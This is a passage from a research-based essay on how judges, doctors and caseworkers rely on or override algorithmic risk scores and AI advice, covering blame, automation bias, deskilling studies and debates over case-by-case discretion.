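Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required pretrial officers to include the risk level in the phone call, which they could previously leave out. Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail, because they had a milder label and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points would be the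 effect of the recommendation if judges had always heard the risk level.

Albright checked that condition at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there grew only slightly after the law, which implies that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the moderate-high cutoff were released without money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate of such releases by 30 to 40 percent.

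A second check used misdemeanor cases in which the defendant had no risk factors, so any judge could see that the defendant was low-risk. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the judge. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. A judge releases a defendant without money bail when

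chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct < cost of detention

Detaining a defendant and releasing one who then commits misconduct both carry penalties for the judge, such as public criticism or a lost election. If the penalty is 5 for misconduct and 1 for detention, the judge releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. Suppose the legislature then recommends release, and the judge can point to that advice if something goes wrong. If this removes 30 percent of the blame, the penalty for misconduct falls to 3.5 and the cut-off rises to 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29 percent. The judge now releases a defendant with a 25 percent chance of misconduct without having learned anything new about him.

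Albright's own rule also allows for defendants who pay their bail and are released. If half of defendants pay, money bail leads to detention only half the time, and its expected loss falls to 0.5. The cut-off becomes 10 percent without the recommendation and 14 percent with it. The judge is stricter, but the recommendation raises the cut-off by the same proportion as before.

A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because it makes release harder to defend. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Fear of similar blame could help explain why ICE officers almost never overrode advice to detain.

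The Kentucky data show convincingly that the recommendation itself changed decisions. They are weaker evidence that blame was the reason, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may instead have obeyed a statute that used the word "shall," or accepted the legislature's view of how much risk was tolerable. Some may have wanted to avoid giving even a two-word reason. The blame explanation has some anecdotal support from New York, where some judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

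It is also uncertain whether software can protect anyone from blame for long. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault for a harm among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. A third of them gave the system some of the blame. When they learned that it could not legally bear fault, they often shifted that share to the victim and the user. Kentucky's judges were better protected, since voters could blame the legislators who wrote the recommendation.

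### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Doctors face a more specific form of blame, the malpractice suit. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University asked more than 1,300 people to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

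| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI made no clear difference unless participants also learned how rarely the AI was wrong. Evidence that the AI raised many false alarms helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case but had less effect in the cancer case. Bernstein suspects people assume AI "gets everything perfect" until told otherwise, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*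 (2025).

The order of work also affects blame. In a follow-up, 282 participants judged a case in which the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Nearly 75 percent found the radiologist at fault if she had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 percent if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Baird on the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

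The patient was ill in both experiments, so neither tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through a needless procedure. The results therefore give radiologists much more reason to accept an AI's positive findings than its negative ones.

Liability could also affect the choice of treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a different one, with or against an AI's advice, and participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Following the AI raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the patient received. The nonstandard dose scored 5.16 when the AI recommended it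 and 4.74 when it didn't, while the standard dose scored 5.45 and 5.03.

The researchers also surveyed 248 physicians in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians judged a nonstandard dose more harshly when it went against the AI's advice than when it followed that advice. The AI's advice made no significant difference to how they judged the standard dose.

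Each of these experiments found that rejecting an AI's advice can look bad after a patient is harmed. But the participants read short stories alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury, and the experiments didn't show that jurors' opinions affect what doctors do. *Radiologist burnout* reports that over 52 percent of respondents in a survey of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings, which a patient's lawyer could use. Fear of liability might explain why radiologists in one hospital system rejected fewer and fewer of an AI's positive findings, but growing confidence in the software might also explain it.

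### Attention and prior belief

Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it, or to act on wrong advice despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It adds that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behavior. That fits the mammogram experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions after seeing ten correct ones.

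Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, ran a series of Dutch experiments to test whether people trust an algorithm more than they trust a human expert. Participants had to decide on the employment of schoolteachers. They saw a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the human expert's.

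The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants followed the poor prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, in which advice has more influence when it matches a prejudice. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

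For a later version of the paper, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either, and the ethnic pattern was, if anything, reversed. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. It is hard to know how civil servants would behave in an ordinary year, or outside a survey.

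These results are compatible with the radiology experiments, which tested something different. The Dutch participants could have accepted bad advice too readily from both sources, and the comparison would still have shown no automation bias. The radiologists' errors show that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not that it misleads them because a computer gave it. They might make similar mistakes if the advice came from an equally fallible colleague.

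There is some evidence of selective adherence among working professionals. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers and found that the officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. The Colorado screening teams who accepted scores they agreed with and disputed the others behaved similarly. This isn't always a bias, because an officer with good information the tool lacks should be more confident when it agrees with her and should sometimes reject its advice when it doesn't. It becomes a bias when she discounts unwelcome advice more than its accuracy justifies. To tell whether she does, researchers need to know whether she or the tool was right.

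*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the closest recent test of automation bias, did not repeat the Dutch design, but it also recorded whether the person or the tool was right. It compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The cadets' training may have protected them against bad advice, but it did not seem to make them more willing to take good advice.

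Snow's interviews with street-level bureaucrats in *From satisficing to artificing* suggest that few simply defer to algorithmic tools. Most often, they said they combined the tool with their own judgment, and some said they ignored it. However, people are bad at noticing their own inattention, and a caseworker who clicks "accept" after a glance may sincerely believe she has weighed the case.

### Caseload, paperwork and supervisors

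A professional can disagree with a tool and still follow it because an override takes too long. Suppose a caseworker has 40 cases in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes for each, and disagrees with the tool in eight of them. If each override requires a ten-minute written justification, overriding all eight would take 80 minutes, enough time for almost seven other cases. She will probably save her overrides for the worst errors. She will then appear in the agency's statistics to agree with the tool almost all the time.

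Research on automation bias gives this some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased over-reliance, but no experiment described so far isolates the effect of the paperwork. The comparison between Poland and Kentucky fits this explanation, since Polish counselors had to type a reason while Kentucky judges could say "flight risk" on the phone. However, the two groups also differed in many other ways, including their job security and the decision they were making.

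Supervisors can make an override futile as well as slow. After ICE removed release from its tool's recommendations, supervisors became more likely to reverse officers who still proposed release. An officer who expects to be reversed has little reason to propose it. Requiring a supervisor's approval had a less clear effect in Allegheny County, where workers investigated high-risk reports just as often when a software fault hid the mandatory flag.

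Whether monitoring leads professionals to question a tool probably depends on what they are accountable for. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. But Polish counselors who knew that the ministry could inspect every change to the tool's output rarely made one, and targets reportedly discouraged an American insurer's care coordinators from departing from predicted nursing-home stays. People who must defend the quality of a decision have a reason to check the tool. If managers count only departures from the tool, agreeing with it is the safest course, even when it is wrong. This explanation fits the cases, but a proper test would randomly assign the two kinds of monitoring within one agency.

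### Reasons for ignoring a tool

Professionals may resist a tool because it threatens their expertise, though this explanation is poorly established. A radiologist with a decade of training might resent a machine that does part of her job, and a judge might think a twelve-question checklist demeans the office. The radiologists who gave an AI's chest X-ray predictions too little weight could have felt threatened, or they could have overestimated their own accuracy. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving professionals the same advice from an algorithm and from a respected colleague. Professionals who feel threatened should reject the advice more often when it comes from the algorithm.

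Other professionals ignore a score because it adds nothing they can use. A screener who has spent ten minutes reading a family's file already knows much of what went into the score, and Eiermann and colleagues found that teams disregarded scores in the middle of the range. Disregarding a score can be rational. Suppose a screener puts the risk at 40 percent and investigates every case above 20 percent. If a low score would only reduce her estimate to 30 percent, she would still investigate, so she loses nothing by not looking at it. Ignoring the score would be a mistake only if it were accurate enough to bring her estimate below 20 percent.

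Symbolic compliance is harder to detect. Staff open the tool, record its result and then decide as they would have done anyway. Albright cites ethnographic research by Christin and by Pruss that found a "decoupling" between how agencies expect staff to use algorithms and how staff use them. The Wisconsin caseworkers went further by choosing CANS ratings that would produce a suitable payment, then following the result. Ethnographers have documented such behavior well, but nobody knows how common it is. Agencies tend to record whether a professional consulted a tool or agreed with it, and staff who comply symbolically can do well on both measures.

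### Do people and AI do better together?

Following or ignoring a tool would matter little if people did each in the right cases. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, to make results from different tasks comparable.

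People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (an effect size of 0.23). The losses occurred in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do in most decisions about bail or benefits. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

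The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
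| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That would explain the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, most of whom predicted worse than the algorithm and also overrode it in the wrong cases. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly concludes from earlier research that people are typically wrong about when to depart from advice.

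In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update in which AI agents find and analyze the studies. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The update leaves out simple predictive models, so it provides no direct evidence about risk scores. Both reviews average results from very different experiments, many with students or paid online participants, and can't predict what will happen in a particular court or clinic.

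Some experiments do find that people improve on a strong AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, outperformed the model alone, and those who drew out its reasoning and checked it for errors seemed to gain most. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked people to make 25 hiring decisions each, with advice from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed for people who would take its advice only where they were unsure. People who used it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. Poor results elsewhere may therefore be due to advice designed as though people would always follow it.

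### Which causes lead to over-reliance, and which to neglect?

| Condition | Likelier mistake | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends the action that is safer for the professional | Over-reliance | Good for the effect of recommendations, indirect for blame |
| Overrides take time, and managers count them | Over-reliance | Several field cases, no experiment that isolates the cause |
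| The tool has recently been right many times | Over-reliance | Laboratory experiments, mainly in radiology |
| The advice contradicts a view already formed | Neglect | Reasonable, but mixed among civil servants |
| The score repeats what is in the file | Neglect, often harmless | Observation of a few agencies |
| The tool threatens the professional's expertise | Neglect | Weak |

Fear of blame can lead officials to rely on a tool too much or too little, depending on what it recommends. Kentucky's recommendations made judges more lenient, but in the worked example the judge still bears 70 percent of the blame for a release that goes wrong, so she has good reason to keep overriding advice to release. An official advised to detain can avoid nearly all the blame by agreeing. An agency that wants to know whether its staff rely too much on a tool should therefore count overrides of lenient and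 harsh advice separately. The average of the two rates could seem acceptable even if staff accepted almost every harsh recommendation and rejected most of the lenient ones.

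## Does professional judgment weaken when a tool does part of the work?

To find out whether professionals have lost skill, researchers have to test how well they decide without a tool, because override rates can't show this. Experienced professionals might lose an ability they once had, or people who start their careers with a tool might never acquire it. Researchers can test for the first by comparing the same people before and after they start using a tool, and for the second by comparing newcomers who trained with a tool to newcomers who trained without one. Few studies make either comparison, and most of those that do concern medicine.

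### An accounting firm without its software

Both problems seem to have occurred in an accounting firm in northern Europe. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the firm began using software in 2008 to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software did the calculations and produced the tax report. In 2015 managers moved the firm to a single accounting system that lacked these functions. The accountants had to do the work in Excel and struggled because they had forgotten how.

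One of them, whom the researchers call Sue, had long experience with fixed assets but now felt unsure how to do the task. Two others, Amy and Mary, had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points. Amy remembered not paying attention during internal training because the software already handled the rules.

The software had also removed a source of feedback. The tax office used to query the firm's reports often, which showed the accountants where they had gone wrong. Once the software eliminated most errors, queries became rare, and Mary answered the remaining ones by copying the software's suggested text. The accountants could also view explanations of the software's calculations, but they rarely did. Nobody noticed the loss of skill for seven years because the reports were correct.

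The account relies on interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before 2008, so it explains how skill can fade but can't show how much skill was lost. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that an accounting manager at the firm still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. That view is defensible, since the firm got seven years of accurate reports in return for a laborious period of relearning.

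Research on memory and practice gives some reason to expect the same in other professions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites findings that unused mental skills fade faster than unused physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for example, keep their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Judging a case is almost entirely mental work. But the accountants had stopped doing the calculations altogether, while a call screener with a risk score still reads the report and decides what to do.

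### Finding polyps without AI

Skill is easier to measure in colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports finding only one study, from Poland, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centers that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before AI's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 procedures after. The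 decline remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could significantly affect how many adenomas they found.

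The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen male doctors. It fell most at the centers where it started highest, and unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average even when nothing has changed.

Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, no better than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. If they had lost skill, the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. But a change in patients could also have lowered the later detection rates, both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

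*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer. The 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
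|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but the trial found no significant change in either group's unaided performance between the first and last phases.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become used to waiting for its marks. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such habit would have had time to fade. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline, if real, may have been temporary. But their trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23 percent. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, so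 their unchanged result could hide slower learning.

Other evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later independent colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but it included only six doctors. A larger study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over the three years after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

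Doctors can detect fewer growths without AI even when their medical skill hasn't declined. In a letter on the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their effort to other parts of the procedure, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

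### Why a family is harder to judge than a polyp

Spotting a polyp is a narrow skill. The growth is either on the screen or not, the doctor has seconds to notice it, and a laboratory can later confirm what it was. A child protection worker has to decide whether a caller is reliable, whether a bare kitchen means neglect or a bad week, and whether the facts meet the legal standard for an investigation. Two competent workers may disagree on these questions, and no laboratory test can show which of them is right.

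The colonoscopy results could therefore overstate or understate the problem for child protection agencies. A lapse in visual attention may develop within weeks and disappear as quickly, while reasoning about families may be more durable. But if that reasoning did weaken, an agency would have much more trouble detecting it than a clinic that can count adenomas every month, because an agency that closes a report may never find out whether the child was safe.

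### New and experienced screeners in Allegheny County

The closest evidence on child protection comes from Allegheny County, where some hotline workers had screened calls before the county introduced its risk score and others had not. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) analyzed 28,736 reports from December 2016 to the end of 2019. It compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the county introduced the score, with 16 junior screeners, who had started afterwards and handled at least 300. Another 49 people, mostly temporary staff, handled the rest.

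Junior screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely than senior screeners' did. For otherwise similar reports, each additional point in the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points with a junior screener and 0.8 with a senior one. From the lowest score, 1, to the highest, 20, the chance rose by about 21 percentage points with a junior screener and 15 with a senior one.

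If people who start with a score never learn to judge reports without it, we would expect them to follow it more closely, as the juniors did. But the pattern could have other causes. Seniors investigated more reports than juniors at every score, and the researchers estimate that the gap shrank from about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 to about 4 points at a score of 20. The juniors' decisions therefore tracked the score more closely because seniors were more willing to investigate low-scoring families. That willingness could reflect better judgment, or a habit of caution formed before the tool existed.

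The senior screeners had also stayed in a job that many people leave, so they may have differed from their colleagues from the start. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. New workers may also rely more on any guidance, including a supervisor's opinion or a paper checklist. To separate the effect of the tool from that of inexperience, researchers would need to study new screeners in a similar county that doesn't use a score.

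Two other findings are evidence against a failure to learn. The temporary staff, who had either little experience with the tool or no experience before its introduction, followed the score no more closely than the seniors did. Junior screeners also coped as well as seniors with the software fault that made some scores too low. When a report without the mandatory flag displayed a score that was too low, an investigation was about 14 points more likely among seniors and 15 among juniors than for similar reports that displayed the same score correctly. This partly answers a question Fogliato and colleagues left open, whether people hired after the tool's introduction would catch its errors. They did, at least while they worked alongside colleagues who had learned the job without it.

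Cheng and Chouldechova did not measure whether either group made better decisions. A junior who follows the score closely may be missing what a senior would notice, or may be avoiding a senior's excessive caution.

### Forms in Queensland

Field research in Australia offers more direct evidence about learning. For *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), Gillingham and Humphreys observed how workers in Queensland used four Structured Decision Making tools, which are standard assessments for the early stages of a case, and concluded that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. A later article, *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), raises in its subtitle the question of whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". The article concludes that the tools may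 impair professional development and stresses the importance of how an organization views them in relation to its workers' expertise.

However, Gillingham (2014) reports that workers didn't use one of the tools, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, to make decisions, and considered it "just another form to fill in". If it harmed their learning, then, it must have done so indirectly. Filling it in may have used up time that a new worker could have spent with families or an experienced colleague, or managers may have accepted a completed form as proof of a sound assessment. The research had no comparison group of new workers without the tools, so it can't show whether workers would have developed more expertise without them. Queensland still uses some of these tools, including assessments of safety and of parents' and children's needs, under a policy that took effect in April 2025 (Queensland Government,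 *Structured Decision Making*, 2025).

### Practice, feedback and discussion

A tool could weaken judgment by leaving people fewer cases to practice on. This is most likely where software decides some cases by itself. If Kentucky automatically releases most people charged with minor offenses, a new judge will see fewer ordinary defendants to compare the difficult ones with. A professional who studies the file before reading a score loses much less practice.

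People also learn little from practice without feedback. That may be why the more experienced judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study were no more likely to outperform the algorithm than less experienced ones. Where unaided experience hasn't produced much skill, there is less for a tool to erode. The accounting firm was different because the tax office had regularly told the accountants about their mistakes.

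Discussion of difficult cases may matter most in social work, because newcomers can hear why an experienced colleague distrusts a report that looks convincing. If a score settles the question early, they may hear only the score. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured it, and some tools prompt discussion, as 7ei did in Wisconsin.

Professionals can lose confidence as well as ability. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of AI in cancer care, quotes a physicist: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." If their own answers are still right, the physicist still has the skill but isn't using it. Clinicians in the study also reported becoming less sharp at planning treatment by hand, but we can't tell from such reports whether they lost ability or confidence.

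A tool can also direct attention to the right facts, as it seems to have done in the Colorado trial, but the benefit may last only while the tool is in use. The benefit seemed to disappear whenever the score was temporarily unavailable, which suggests that the teams had not learned to focus on those facts unprompted.

### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether a tool weakens discretionary judgment, an agency could randomly assign new call screeners to work with or without a risk score for their first year. Both groups would then screen reports without the score for several months. The agency would assign these reports at random so that both groups received equally serious ones. If the screeners who had trained with the score did worse, the tool would have held back their learning.

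A separate trial would test whether experienced screeners' judgment weakens when they use the score. Researchers would measure the screeners' unaided decisions before half of them began using it, immediately after it was removed, and six months later. The last measurement would show whether any decline was temporary, like the one Pedersen and colleagues suspect in Poland.

Researchers need an outcome measure that is independent of both the tool and the agency's own decisions. If they counted a decision as correct whenever it matched the score or predicted a child's removal, people who had learned to think like the tool would appear more skilled. Hospital visits for injuries, which the Colorado trial counted, would be a better measure. Researchers would also have to count investigations, since a group could reduce injuries by investigating more families.

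Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 16.6 percent of the children screened by one group of screeners later had an injury-related admission, compared with 14 percent of those screened by the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,000 children per group, all screened during the unaided months. They would need still more because children who share a screener don't provide independent evidence about the training. The whole Colorado trial covered fewer than 6,000 children, so several counties would probably have to take part.

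## Is case-by-case judgment worth keeping?

An agency has a reason to test and preserve its staff's judgment only if that judgment is worth having. Few people mind that accountants no longer add up long columns by hand. If software made fairer and more accurate decisions than judges or caseworkers, the loss of their skill might matter just as little. Defenders of discretion reply that a fair decision requires somebody to consider the particular person, while critics say this is how people in the same position end up being treated differently.

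### Judging the person instead of the group

Geddes argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individual justice, which means judging people on their own circumstances. A court's view of a person has traditionally been credible because the court evaluated that person carefully, while an algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population. If 80 of 100 past defendants with a certain record returned to court, there is good reason to expect the next one to return, but that figure isn't a finding about him as an individual.

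Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, noted that European law had embraced such a right and that American law was moving the same way, but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. This raises the question of what the human would contribute.

One reason to keep case-by-case judgment is that people can deal with cases the rule-makers never imagined. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) retells how Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, saw a photo of a white family with a Black child, under a caption that likened the child to a pet. Facebook banned dehumanizing speech, but she couldn't persuade her manager to remove the post, apparently because the rules didn't cover a meaning that came from the picture and caption together. Narayanan adds that people experience officials without discretion as cold and even cruel.

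Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, offers a fuller account, drawn partly from eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. On Zacka's first morning, the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments, at the start of the season when they came for help with heating costs. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka wanted first to drop everything and help, then to put the man in his place, and finally said that he was just doing his job. That afternoon a case manager had a free slot and told Zacka to send her anyone he thought needed it, so whether a visitor got help that day depended partly on a new receptionist's opinion.

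Officials who settle into sympathy, firmness or detachment become what Zacka calls caregivers, enforcers or indifferent. Each type attends to one part of the job, but the public is entitled to efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect together. For example, turning away everyone without an appointment was efficient and treated visitors alike, but some of them had taken time off work to come. Zacka argues that rules can settle only some of these conflicts in advance, because trying to settle them all would mean prejudging cases nobody had yet seen. Frontline work therefore needs people who can move between these responses as the case requires.

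Zacka's account also gives a reason to doubt officials, since the pressures of the job tend to push them toward one narrow response. An agency that keeps human judgment but gives officials four minutes per case may get very little of what Zacka values.

### Mercy, proportion and reasons

Some mercy depends on discretion. A judge shows mercy by imposing a lighter sentence than an offense would ordinarily call for, as Virginia's judges may have done when they were lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores. A legislature could write such leniency into a rule, but then every defendant under a certain age would be entitled to it, including those for whom the judge saw no reason to be lenient.

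Proportionality depends less on case-by-case judgment. When Dutch officials reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit over one missing receipt, the penalty was far out of proportion to the mistake, but software could have applied a proportional rule. Discretion matters here mainly as a safeguard against bad rules, because officials who see the first absurd result could correct it before the legislature changes the law.

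People affected by a decision also need to know the reasons for it so they can respond to them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that people should be able to see the data about them, understand why they received a decision and have somebody review it. None of the eight prediction tools they examined seemed to allow this adequately. They add that doing it properly would use up much of the savings expected from the software.

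Human reasons can be poor too. A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation by saying "flight risk", and people can invent reasons after deciding. But even an invented reason gives the defendant something to dispute. A defendant who is told he has no fixed address can produce a lease. He could also use the lease to dispute his score on Kentucky's checklist, which includes an item on his address, so the duty to give reasons is a much stronger objection to opaque models than to simple scores.

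### Unequal treatment and better predictions

The most direct objection to discretion is that it makes justice depend on who is on duty. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan write that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently. Kenneth Culp Davis, whose definition of discretion researchers still quote, wanted agencies to confine unnecessary discretion. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgments "noise". Such errors don't cancel out, because if one judge is too harsh and another too lenient, both have decided cases wrongly, even though their average may be correct.

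In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas generally did at least as well. He and William Grove reached the same conclusion from a much larger body of research in 1996. Formulas are also consistent, whereas an expert may weigh the same fact differently depending on the last case she saw.

A formula can predict better than experts and still not predict well. Wang and colleagues cite research by Dressel and Farid, which found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. A formula using only two facts about each defendant was nearly as accurate, although COMPAS had access to 137. Some of what determines whether a person reoffends happens after the court decides, so neither a judge nor a model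 can take it into account.

Even modestly accurate predictions might improve a system that makes many decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated an algorithm that chose which defendants to jail before trial. According to figures that Narayanan quotes, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. In the simulation, the algorithm also reduced racial disparities. Part of the gain may come from overruling judges' leniency toward young defendants.

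An older worry about discretion concerns the power it gives officials more than the accuracy of their decisions. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 called for "a government of laws and not of men." Zacka accepts that discretion risks arbitrary treatment, personal domination, bias and corruption, especially when the official is unelected. Many of the people he turned away seemed to hide their anger, perhaps because they needed his help to get heating fuel. A person with a clear right to a benefit doesn't need to please the receptionist. Software protects that independence only if its rules are public and correct, because its designers also have discretion.

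### Do people generalize too?

A judge who gives weight to a defendant's remorse is relying on what she knows of other remorseful defendants. Even if she has never counted how many of them reoffended, she is generalizing from a group, as a statistical model does, and usually from fewer cases. Individual justice can't mean judging without generalizations, because every prediction depends on them.

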